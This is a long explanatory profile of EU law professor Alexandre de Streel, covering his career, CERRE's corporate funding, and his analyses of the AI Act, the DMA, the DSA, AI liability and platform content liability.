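# Alexandre de Streel on the EU AI Act and digital regulation

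## Who is Alexandre de Streel, and which laws does he write about?

Alexandre de Streel is a professor of European law at the University of Namur, in Belgium, and academic director of the digital research programme at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. He writes about how the European Union regulates telecommunications, online platforms, data and artificial intelligence, and about which authorities should enforce the rules. He repeatedly discusses four EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act.

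### Career

De Streel has a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence and a second degree, in economics, from the Université catholique de Louvain, according to the University of Namur's *Alexandre De Streel* page. He has worked for a Belgian deputy prime minister, for Belgium's Permanent Representation to the EU (the diplomatic mission that negotiates draft EU laws on the country's behalf) and for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. At the Commission he worked in DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, according to Competition Policy International's *Alexandre de Streel*, an older biography that also mentions that he advised the Commission and the European Parliament on regulating online platforms. He has also chaired the Commission's expert group on the online platform economy.

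His Namur courses for 2026–27 include EU law and European competition law in the information society, and he is a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges and at Sciences Po Paris. He also chairs Namur's Digital Institute, according to the GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *Alexandre De Streel* page.

De Streel decides cases as an assessor at the Belgian Competition Authority, which pursues cartels and abuses of dominant positions and reviews the larger mergers. In September 2013 the Belgian cabinet approved a draft decree appointing him for six years, according to news.belgium.be's *Benoeming van de assessoren van de Belgische Mededingingsautoriteit* (2013). In February 2022 the cabinet approved another six-year term for him as one of sixteen assessors, eight French-speaking and eight Dutch-speaking (Belgian Competition Authority press release of the same title, 2022). An assessor's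 job resembles a judge's. According to E.CA Economics (2022), the authority's president and two assessors form the Competition College for each case, and the College rules on infringement cases that the investigators have not settled or closed, and on all mergers outside the simplified procedure.

He publishes most of his policy writing through CERRE. An incomplete list on CERRE's *Alexandre de Streel* page has sixteen publications from December 2017 to January 2025. Eleven came out between February 2020 and May 2021, when the Commission was preparing and then proposing the DMA and the DSA. Two concern AI: *Explaining the Black Box* (February 2020) and a paper on liability rules for AI (March 2021). Both came out before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

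Competition Policy International calls him CERRE's "Academic Co-Director", while CERRE's *Annual Review 2025* lists him as the academic director, alongside five co-directors. His role makes him one of the people responsible for the scientific quality of everything CERRE publishes, including his own papers.

### CERRE, its members and its money

CERRE was founded in 2010. According to Todesco's *Bocconi among the founders of CERRE*, its thirteen founding members included the water and waste company Veolia, the telecoms operator Belgacom and the electricity grid operator Elia, together with national regulators and universities. Companies, regulators and university research centres are all still members, and companies and regulators have equal rights. A firm and the authority that supervises it can therefore discuss the same draft together.

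According to CERRE's current independence policy, membership fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024, and contributions to research projects made up the rest. The split was about 40 to 60 when CERRE (2021) published an earlier version of the policy. Companies and public institutions may sponsor projects, but regulatory agencies, which do pay membership fees, may not.

In return, members can suggest research projects, comment on the scope of planned ones and join steering committees, where they can supply data and case studies and review drafts, according to CERRE's membership brochure (2026). The authors must consider every comment from a sponsor, but they decide which to accept. A senior academic reviews each publication, and since October 2021 CERRE has required its academics to declare conflicts of interest. The brochure also offers steering committee members the chance to "engage directly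 with the academic authors", which conflicts with CERRE's independence policy that all communication between academics and sponsors goes through its staff.

De Streel wrote two recent CERRE papers with Zach Meyers, CERRE's director of research, and both disclose support or input from CERRE members. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) names eight on its opening page: Amazon, Apple, Booking, Microsoft, the chipmaker Qualcomm, the broadcaster Media For Europe, and the Irish and Greek telecoms regulators, ComReg and EETT. *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (June 2026) credits "several CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft". The word "including" leaves the list open, even though CERRE promises always to name a project's supporters. CERRE members, regulators, EU officials and civil society groups also discussed drafts in that paper's series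 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it.

Both papers state that CERRE completes its research "in accordance with the strictest academic independence", that the sponsors are not responsible for the contents, and that the views are the authors' alone.

Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all bound by the DMA, gave support or input to work on how the EU should write and enforce laws of that kind. The disclosures do not show how much each company paid, or whether it paid at all, because "support and/or input" covers both money and comments. For the two regulators it presumably means comments, given the rule against sponsorship by regulators. The disclosures also do not show which passages changed after a sponsor read them. They are not enough to conclude that a company bought a recommendation.

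Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group critical of the tech industry's lobbying, reported that CERRE received funding from all six companies whose DMA compliance the Commission examined at public workshops in March 2024, and that none of the think tank staff who registered for those workshops disclosed such a link. *Big Tech Lobbying* (LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, 2020) found that Amazon failed to declare its tie to CERRE in the EU's lobbying register until after a complaint.

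In *Innovation or irrelevance*, SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates corporations, grants that each think tank may believe its own analysis, but argues that technology companies pay for that analysis because it will mostly support their positions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank with technology companies among its backers, replied that this attacks the author and evades the substance. Both points seem right but incomplete. Funding can influence which questions get studied, and which sincere views get heard in Brussels, without changing a sentence in any paper. CERRE's mixed membership is some protection, because its members often want opposite things. Media For Europe, for example, competes with the big platforms for advertising.

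It makes sense to judge de Streel's arguments on their merits and to check them more carefully where a conclusion suits a sponsor. In their 2025 paper, de Streel and Meyers argue that the EU should not regulate a sector more strictly merely because no European companies operate in it, a conclusion American platforms would welcome. They also set out a plan for a powerful EU digital regulator, which those platforms have much less obvious reason to welcome.

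### The four laws

**The GDPR**, which has applied since May 2018, protects people's rights over their personal data. It binds almost any organisation, public or private and of any size, that handles the data of people in the EU. The organisation needs a legal ground to handle the data, such as consent or a contract. It must collect no more than its stated purpose requires, keep the data secure, and let people see, correct, move and in many cases delete their data. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

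**The DMA** applies to far fewer companies, only "gatekeepers", whose platforms many businesses depend on to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. By October 2024 there were seven: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft. They may not, for example, favour their own products over competitors' on their platforms or merge personal data from different services without consent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They must also let users carry their data elsewhere and open their devices to rival app stores. Competition law usually requires an authority to prove harm case by case after the event, whereas the DMA sets the rules beforehand.

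**The DSA** covers online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. They must give users a way to report illegal content, explain their decisions to remove posts and hear appeals. Marketplaces must be able to trace the identity of the traders who sell on them. Each year, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society, for example to elections or children, act to reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. The EU adopted the DSA and the DMA together in 2022, and many of the same companies fall under both.

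**The AI Act**, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mostly according to what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, which the law allows under conditions. The Commission's examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Organisations that use the systems have lighter duties. The third level requires transparency. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and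 whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act adds almost no obligations for everything else, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly, because the company that trains one cannot know whether a customer will build a game or a recruitment tool with it. The Commission's original proposal did not cover them. Legislators added separate duties after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, amid heavy lobbying that SOMO describes in detail. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give the firms that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the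 models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. Standards bodies had fallen behind on the technical standards meant to help companies comply, and the Omnibus gives everyone more time. The National Law Review reports a sixteen-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Systems inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, have until August 2028. The National Law Review also warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. The Omnibus added a ninth ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent and on AI-generated child abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus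 also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, and COBALT, another law firm, stresses that the transparency duties kept their original date.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ninth ban (sexual images) | none | 2 December 2026 |
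| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's most demanding rules for ordinary businesses therefore won't apply for at least another year, so anything de Streel or his critics say about their costs and benefits is still a forecast.

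## What does he think good regulation looks like, and does the AI Act meet the test?

De Streel and Zach Meyers set out a general theory of good regulation in their November 2025 paper and apply it to the AI Act in a few paragraphs. They defend the Act's rules on how companies use AI, but they think legislators were too ready to be strict because Europe had few AI companies to lose.

### The general test

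Europe has high wages and expensive energy, so it cannot compete on price, and de Streel and Meyers think it can stay competitive only by inventing things and selling them. They therefore want innovation to be an explicit aim of EU regulation. A regulator of a digital market would consider investment and new products as well as prices, because over the long run new products tend to benefit consumers more than price cuts do. They also warn that firms can come to rely on a helpful rule instead of taking risks, so even good rules need frequent review. They add that some innovation is useless or harmful, and that lawmakers may then have good reason to steer it, even if that slows innovation.

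De Streel and Meyers' next principle is technological neutrality, which means that services with the same function should face the same rules. Their main example is messaging. EU telecoms law used to cover services that carried signals over a network. This included phone calls and text messages but not internet calls and chat apps, which ran over the customer's internet connection. Traditional operators, mostly European, had duties that their mostly foreign rivals did not, until a new telecoms code removed the distinction. De Streel and Meyers see a similar problem in television, where broadcasters complain of heavier duties than on-demand services have. A broadcaster, Media For Europe, supported the paper, so the television example needs more checking than the telecoms one.

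Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, give two further reasons for neutrality. A neutral law lasts longer, because legislators don't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes. It also lets customers, rather than the state, decide which technology wins.

De Streel and Meyers also think rules should be proportionate to risk, though they accept that strict rules can sometimes help business. European manufacturers mostly sell expensive, high-quality goods, and high standards can stop cheap substitutes from undercutting them. High standards may also persuade cautious customers to try a new technology. But both are predictions about how a market will react, and de Streel and Meyers want evidence for them before lawmakers base rules on them.

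That evidence should come from impact assessments, the studies the Commission publishes with its proposals. Here the 2025 paper draws on a January 2025 CERRE report that de Streel wrote with Marco Bassini and Mariateresa Maggiolino. An assessment should explain how a rule changes incentives, how firms and consumers will behave as a result, and what users will gain. The DMA's duty to open phones to rival app stores, for example, benefits users only if somebody builds a rival store, developers offer their apps there, people install it, and prices or choice improve. Any of those steps can fail, so a later evaluation should check each one, and lawmakers should change the law if an assumption proves wrong. Where the data are poor, de Streel and Meyers prefer a rough order of magnitude to a precise figure that nobody can support.

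EU practice falls well short of this. In their June 2026 paper for CERRE, the same two authors note that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality controller, has recently rejected about a third of impact assessments at the first attempt. The European Parliament and the national governments then make large amendments without assessing their impact. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fit this complaint well, since legislators added them too late for the original impact assessment to weigh them.

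Once a law is in force, de Streel and Meyers want regulators to begin with guidance and persuasion and to move up to sanctions only when those fail. The idea comes from the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who called it an enforcement pyramid. Competitors, users, auditors and campaign groups would help by reporting breaches. Firms could also use regulatory sandboxes to test new products under a regulator's supervision before a full launch. All of this assumes that firms expect sanctions if they ignore the advice.

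### Principles, and what they cost

In their June 2026 paper, de Streel and Meyers favour more principles-based regulation, which sets out what companies must achieve but lets them choose how. Their example is the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create but doesn't list the measures they must take. A firm with that freedom can more easily comply with several laws that have different aims.

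Flexible rules reduce legal certainty. A company may not know how much risk reduction is enough, and regulators tend to respond with long guidance that can change more often than legislation. De Streel and Meyers therefore propose safe harbours. A company that follows an approved industry standard or guideline would count as compliant, and a company that prefers another method could still use it if it can show that the method achieves the law's aim. They also warn technology firms that flexible rules demand more of them, because they have no checklist for judging when they have done enough.

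Meyers and colleagues concede that general rules can be harder for small firms to apply, since they have to spend more effort talking to regulators and judging the effects of their own technical choices. That is awkward for a theory meant to help young European companies grow.

The AI Act has already run into the certainty problem. Its high-risk duties are broadly worded, such as the requirement that a system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under this principles-based approach, legislators left the detail to technical standards, which were supposed to turn such phrases into requirements an engineer could test and to work as a safe harbour. Companies needed that detail to comply with confidence, but the standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties.

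### Is the AI Act too cautious?

Critics often call EU technology law precautionary, meaning that it restricts things before anyone has shown them to be harmful. De Streel and Meyers reply that this charge "can be overstated" and cite the AI Act's rules on deployment as evidence. They describe these rules as "responsible innovation", meaning that companies must build the law's aims into a product from the start but can largely choose how.

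This describes part of the Act well. Most uses of AI face almost no new duties, and the high-risk requirements take account of the state of the art, so they can change as the technology does. But it fits other parts badly, because the Act bans some practices outright and its high-risk regime follows EU product safety law, which requires providers to show compliance before selling their systems. Pierre Larouche, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, also found that the "responsible innovation" approach still needs a clear explanation, in a study published through CERRE's *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025), a project on how to apply the Act. If specialists still find the approach unclear, companies are unlikely to be able to follow it with confidence.

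### The Mistral argument

De Streel and Meyers are more critical of how legislators decided where to be strict. They argue that legislators impose tough rules most readily in sectors without European companies, because legislators think Europe has nothing to lose there. They call this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the rules stay tough when nobody local objects, and tough rules make it harder for European start-ups to appear.

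Their example is Mistral, a French developer of AI models. They write that some legislators rethought the more onerous proposals during the AI Act negotiations only because Mistral might become a European champion. Mistral had political connections that most start-ups lack, and a company that does not exist yet cannot lobby at all. De Streel and Meyers tentatively conclude that lawmakers who thought about how markets might develop could end up reversing their current approach, setting higher standards where European firms are strong and looser ones where European firms have yet to emerge.

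Harm to users, however, does not depend on where a provider is based. Recruitment software that wrongly rejects an applicant does the same damage whether it comes from Paris or California. Basing standards on the health of European industry also conflicts with the paper's own principle that rules should match risk. Because EU rules bind foreign companies too, looser rules on AI would immediately help the American firms that already lead the market, some of which supported the paper.

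De Streel's earlier work contains a similar reply. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, quote the law professor Gerhard Wagner, who warns that shielding companies from responsibility for harm amounts to "a subsidization of dangerous activities". Wagner was discussing compensation, but his reasoning also applies to safety rules. If a looser standard for start-ups lets more harm through, the people harmed are subsidizing the start-ups.

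The Mistral example is also weak evidence that strict rules stop start-ups from forming. It shows only that a well-connected company changed some legislators' minds, and Mistral's founders started the company in 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the Act.

A narrower argument for helping small firms still holds, because documentation, audits and legal advice cost a start-up far more than Google relative to revenue, and some of that work may do little for safety. Lawmakers could cut the least useful duties or scale them to a company's size. That would help small firms of any nationality without putting users at greater risk. The Commission's Omnibus proposal moved in this direction by offering simplified compliance to somewhat larger firms as well as small and medium-sized ones.

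### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Other CERRE academics wrote the think tank's detailed papers on the AI Act. The Implementation Forum published Larouche's legal study and a technical one by Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, who is also the named author of CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche contains CERRE's case against the Act's test for dangerous models. De Streel and Meyers cite it for their definition of technological neutrality, so he shares its starting point, but the conclusions are those of its three authors.

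The test counts the arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The total rises with the size of the model and the amount of training data, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model above this threshold may still not count as general-purpose if it can only do a narrow task.

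The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^25 operations. A provider whose model passes it must notify the Commission. The provider may argue that the model lacks the advanced capabilities that justify the label, but under the Act this argument should succeed only in exceptional cases. Computing also helps determine who is responsible for a modified model. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.

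Meyers and colleagues object that this departs from neutrality, because it sorts models by how developers built them and not by what they can do. The count can miss dangerous models. In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student", which can come close to the teacher's performance with a fraction of the computing. The student may inherit the teacher's risks and still fall below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a student counts as part of the original model only if the same developer made it. The count can also catch models that pose little risk. Meanwhile, companies and officials spend time counting operations, and some companies may try to game the result. Meyers and colleagues suggest that the number of users would be more neutral and harder to manipulate.

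Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, take a different view of systemic risk in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Meyers and colleagues summarise. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. More capable models attract more users who rely on them, and can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Regulators can also measure computing early, before release, and outsiders can check the figure. Heim and Koessler see the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely. They accept that it would become less useful if greater scale stopped making models more capable.

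The amount of computing seems a better first filter than the number of users. A model has no users until its developer releases it, and for some of the worst harms, such as help with building a weapon, one malicious user may be enough. But distillation is a problem, and it will grow as small models improve. The Act partly addresses this, since the Commission can also add models to the systemic-risk category based on their capabilities and can adjust the threshold.

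The two sides disagree less than the talk of neutrality suggests. Meyers and colleagues agree that the threshold helped get the system started. They expect the AI Office to rely less on the threshold as the Office gains experience, because few companies build models this large and the Office can examine them individually.

### Explaining decisions

De Streel wrote *Explaining the Black Box* (2020) with the computer scientists Adrien Bibal and Benoît Frénay and the lawyer Michael Lognoul. The paper deals with how machine learning models can produce accurate answers without giving reasons that a person can follow. They found that European law has no single duty to explain. A company may have to disclose only the main factors behind a decision, whereas a public authority must justify its decision in fact and law, and a court must answer the parties' arguments. They then matched these duties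 to the explanations computer scientists can provide, from a list of the most important factors to a simplified picture of the whole model.

Under their approach, the explanation required depends on who is deciding and what is at stake. De Streel later argued similarly that rules should be proportionate to risk. The AI Act now gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not a full account of how the model works.

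### Who pays when AI causes harm?

De Streel's work on AI liability began with *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (2021), a CERRE report written with the lawyer Miriam Buiten and the economist Martin Peitz. Under ordinary fault rules, a victim must prove that somebody was at fault, that damage occurred and that the fault caused it. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Since 1985 the EU has had a form of strict liability for defective products, but it was unclear whether downloaded software counted as a product.

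In the 2022 paper, Buiten and colleagues explain why these rules are hard to apply to AI. It is hard to call someone careless for failing to prevent an action that nobody could foresee. It may also be impossible to trace an injury back to a design choice. As systems become more autonomous, control shifts from the user to the producer, though rarely completely.

They then compare the two kinds of liability with an example. Suppose a failure causes €1 million of harm, a suitably careful firm would have had a 1% risk of failure, and this firm's risk was 5%. Four-fifths of the risk is the firm's fault, so it pays €800,000 under a fault rule, compared with the full €1 million under strict liability. In theory both rules encourage the same care, because under either the firm saves €10,000 in expected damages for each percentage point of risk it removes.

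To apply the fault rule, a court must know both the actual risk and the ideal one, which it rarely can. Strict liability avoids that problem but costs innovators more, and may keep some useful products off the market. Buiten and colleagues favour it where failures are rare but hit many people at once. Even then it can fail when several companies share responsibility. If a self-driving car needs both a good sensor and good software, and each supplier pays half the damages, each has too little reason to be careful.

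De Streel and his co-authors reject the idea that any harm caused by an autonomous system proves a defect. Under such a rule, producers would stop calling their products autonomous and write longer manuals, and society would lose the benefits of systems that are imperfect but safer than people. De Streel and his co-authors would instead ask what failure rate is acceptable across all the systems that run the same algorithm. A self-driving car may make a mistake that no human would make and still crash less often overall than human drivers do. This approach is sensible, but the hard part is choosing the rate, and they give no figure.

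They suggest helping victims through a lower standard of proof and duties on companies to disclose evidence, but would not shift the burden of proof to the producer. For owners and users of AI, they would rather build on existing rules for sectors such as transport than create strict liability for a general list of high-risk AI. They argue that the danger of a technology depends on where people use it, and that a list would lead to lawsuits over whether a device is "AI" and whether it is "high-risk". The AI Act relies on similar lists for its safety duties, so the same disputes can arise there.

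In September 2022 the Commission made two proposals on liability, which Buiten, De Streel and Peitz (2023) assessed in the journal version of their paper. One became the new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, can hold producers responsible for missing safety updates, and makes it easier for victims to obtain evidence. These provisions are close to what Buiten, De Streel and Peitz had suggested. The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove that a provider or user of AI was at fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a company's careless use of AI, rather than by a defective product, still depend mainly on national law, which differs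 across the 27 member states.

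## What has he argued about platforms, content and market power in AI?

De Streel was writing about online platforms before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Most of that work is about how far the law should make the largest platforms open up to competitors, and how far any platform should be held responsible for what its users post. Generative AI has since made the competition question more urgent.

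### Which innovators should the DMA help?

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020 to make digital markets fairer and more contestable, meaning easier for new competitors to enter. De Streel and Pierre Larouche called the proposal "a lost child of competition law" in *The European Digital Markets Act* (2021). Laws for a single sector, such as telecoms, usually rest on policy goals that legislators have spelled out, while competition law rests on experience with individual cases. De Streel and Larouche argued that the DMA had neither basis. In a summary of the article, however, they described the DMA's policy choices as often in line with EU regulatory tradition.

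The article centres on a trade-off between incremental and disruptive innovation. A business that depends on a platform, such as an app developer, can improve its own products, which de Streel and Larouche call sustaining innovation. A direct competitor can try to displace the gatekeeper with the same kind of service, such as a better search engine. A newcomer can also offer something so different that people stop needing the old service. The proposal aimed to support all three, and de Streel and Larouche thought it wise to support the businesses that depend on platforms.

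But these aims can conflict. If the law guarantees developers fair terms in Apple's App Store, they will write more and better apps for the iPhone. That is good for iPhone owners, but it makes it harder for another company to replace the smartphone. If Apple were free to impose unfair terms, developers would have more reason to look for an alternative, but they and their customers would be worse off in the meantime, and the alternative may never arrive. A regulator can at least talk to existing developers and check whether a rule helped them, which it can't do with companies that don't exist yet.

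### The DMA after one year

Most gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA from March 2024. For *DMA@1* (2025), de Streel, the competition lawyer Giorgio Monti and Richard Feasey, a former Vodafone policy director, drew on anonymous interviews with three gatekeepers, fourteen businesses that use their platforms, two civil society groups and two national authorities. Nearly all the businesses had dealt with the Commission repeatedly, so the interviews are better evidence of how insiders experienced the process than of what the DMA did for a typical small developer. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft gave the project support or input, but so did Epic Games, which has fought Apple in court over the App Store, and the Dutch, French and British regulators ACM, Arcep and Ofcom.

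The DMA's rules turned out to be much less self-executing than some people had hoped. Gatekeepers complained that they didn't know what would count as compliance and that the Commission was reluctant to tell them. Business users tended to think the rules were clear, or at least that some of the gatekeepers' measures obviously broke them. Both groups may be right because, as Feasey and colleagues point out, it is easier to agree that a measure is unacceptable than to agree on what should replace it.

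They give several reasons for the Commission's reluctance. In competition cases, its officials are used to rejecting inadequate offers until a company makes an acceptable one. Officials often know less about a product than the company does, and may fear that the company will use their guidance against them in court. Some interviewees also thought officials had no clear method for weighing competing considerations. Gatekeepers and business users mostly spoke to the Commission separately, so it had to relay messages between them. Some business users compared the process to a "black box" because they never learned what happened to the information they supplied.

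Feasey and colleagues want the Commission to hold meetings between the two sides about specific technical problems, and to try online forums where businesses afraid of retaliation could post anonymously. Gatekeepers would update their compliance reports whenever they changed something important, instead of once a year. A gatekeeper's compliance officer would also have to give an opinion on whether the company complies, much as an auditor does on accounts. They would turn the DMA staff, who come from two departments, into an independent unit inside the Commission with its own premises and budget, to keep decisions predictable and free of political influence.

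Their most useful proposal concerns specification decisions, in which the Commission sets out what a gatekeeper must do to meet one of its duties. Gatekeepers can ask for such a decision, but Feasey and colleagues knew of none that had, despite complaints about unclear rules. They suggest that the Commission state its view of compliance at the start of a discussion. A gatekeeper that finds the guidance too vague should then request a specification decision, and if it doesn't, the Commission could reasonably treat the guidance as clear. This matters because a gatekeeper can keep its old terms while discussions continue, and so can gain from claiming to be confused.

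### Fines, orders and courts

The Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025, a month after *DMA@1* came out. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either let the company combine their personal data for advertising or pay for an ad-free version.

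On 23 July 2026, the European Commission imposed fines totalling €890 million on Google, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results over competitors' in Google Search, and €430 million for restricting how developers on Google Play could tell customers about offers elsewhere. Google may charge a developer for first bringing it a customer, but the Commission found that Google's fees were too high and that it charged them for too long. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties.

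On 8 July 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to designate Apple as a gatekeeper for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The court treated the App Stores on Apple's various devices as a single service because they all connect developers with users. Apple could still appeal on points of law.

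The Google cases suggest that Feasey and colleagues were right to recommend specification decisions. The investigations that ended in fines took 28 months. The Commission took less than six months to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants and share search data (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). But specification carries no fine, and Android users will not see the changes until July 2027. The threat of a fine may still be necessary, because Google began testing changes to its search results before the Commission fined it, and the Commission called some of them substantial progress.

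In *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft still probably breach the DMA "far too often". This is an advocacy group's claim, not a ruling, and is based on evidence BEUC submitted to the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026.

### Does the DMA work?

A company can comply fully with the DMA and change very little, for example if it opens its phones to rival app stores but nobody builds one. In *Assessing and Improving the DMA’s Impact* (2026), de Streel, Monti and Feasey separate compliance from impact, and they find little public evidence about impact. They want the Commission to make gatekeepers publish standardised figures on how many people switch services, use several at once or take up alternatives, and then to weigh benefits such as new entry and better privacy against compliance costs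 and any loss of innovation. They think this work should start now so that the Commission can make a more mature assessment by 2029.

The Commission published its own review of the DMA in April 2026 and concluded that the law was sound. De Streel had wanted an independent body involved. In *Lessons from the European Commission’s first DMA Review Report* (2026), he wrote that when he asks students to mark their own exams, "they all pass with honours". Even so, he agreed with the Commission that the DMA needed no fundamental revision yet, because it was still new and because of political pressure from the United States. The second reason is weaker, since American pressure may affect when the EU acts but doesn't show whether the law works.

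De Streel also welcomed the Commission's decision not to extend "horizontal interoperability" to social networks for now. The DMA already requires gatekeepers' messaging services to let people exchange messages with users of competing apps. CERRE had advised against a similar duty for social networks, arguing that it would be expensive and that people already put pressure on these networks by using several at once. This conclusion suits Meta. Cost may be the better reason for caution, because someone who uses several networks still can't leave the one where all their friends are.

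He counts several other passages in the review as successes for CERRE, including those on procedure and cooperation between regulators, though the Commission promised only to consider or explore changes on those points.

### Who is responsible for illegal content?

Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts other people's content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. In *The Liability of Online Hosting Platforms* (2018), de Streel, Miriam Buiten and Martin Peitz asked whether this exemption still made sense. Platforms had become much more important since 2000 and carried more terrorist propaganda, hate speech and counterfeit goods.

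Platforms look for illegal material even when the law doesn't require it, but they may not look hard enough. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2020), in *Rethinking liability rules for online hosting platforms*, attribute this partly to externalities, meaning harm that falls on others. For example, a marketplace may earn commission on a fake handbag while the brand loses the sale. Another reason is that customers can rarely see how carefully a marketplace checks its sellers. But if platforms were liable for everything, they would delete anything that looked risky, because they lose almost nothing by removing a lawful post.

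De Streel and his co-authors proposed a compromise in *Liability of online hosting platforms*, their report for CERRE. They would keep the Directive's rules but add "strict effective co-regulation or self-regulation" for the worst material, such as terrorist content and images of child abuse. In co-regulation, companies help write the detailed rules and a public authority makes sure they work. Platforms would therefore have to take more care where the harm is greatest. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz later took a similar approach to AI liability, preferring to adapt existing rules rather than impose strict liability in all cases.

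The DSA also kept the exemption and added new duties. A platform does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, and no government may require it to monitor everything. The main difference is that the DSA's duties depend mostly on the type and size of the service, whereas de Streel and his co-authors focused on how serious the content is. The EU deals with some of the worst content in separate laws, which can be much stricter than co-regulation. Since 2022, for instance, platforms have generally had one hour to remove terrorist content after an authority orders them to.

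Buiten, one of his co-authors, later became more critical of the exemption. In *The Digital Services Act* (2021), Buiten questions whether an exemption designed for passive, neutral hosts suits platforms that moderate content extensively as part of their business. This is a good objection, since a service that chooses which posts each person sees is hardly passive. The DSA relies instead on risk-assessment duties for the largest platforms, but these duties do little for someone already harmed by a particular post.

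De Streel returned to the subject in a study for the European Parliament, *Online Platforms' Moderation of Illegal Content Online* (2020), with Elise Defreyne and three other co-authors. According to CERRE's extract from the study, they described an increasingly complex system in which the e-Commerce Directive set basic rules for all platforms and later laws added others depending on the kind of platform and content. They saw this as a risk-based approach. The DSA has a similar layered structure.

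New rights are also only useful if people use them. At CERRE's *Digital Platforms Summit 2025*, an Irish regulator described efforts to tell people about their rights under the DSA. De Streel then remarked that it is "easier to adopt a law than to change social norms".

### The Observatory's expert group

In March 2021, while the EU was negotiating the DMA and the DSA, de Streel joined the expert group of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy. Its fifteen members advised the Commission on trends, looked for potentially harmful practices, followed new policies and helped the Commission plan its work, according to CERRE's *Alexandre de Streel on expert group to the EU Observatory* (2021). De Streel chaired the group, succeeding Bruno Liebhaberg, the director general of CERRE, a company-funded think tank where de Streel was also a senior figure.

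The group published its best-known work, five final reports, in February 2021, during its first term and before de Streel joined. The EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy lists eight work streams for his term, including online advertising, the power of platforms as infrastructure, algorithmic discrimination, the use of platform technology by autocratic governments, and enforcement. The group also helped evaluate an earlier EU law on how platforms treat their business users.

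### Does the DMA reach generative AI?

The DMA covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. General-purpose AI models, which competition specialists usually call foundation models, are not on the list. A company that makes one can still fall under the DMA if it builds the model into one of the listed services.

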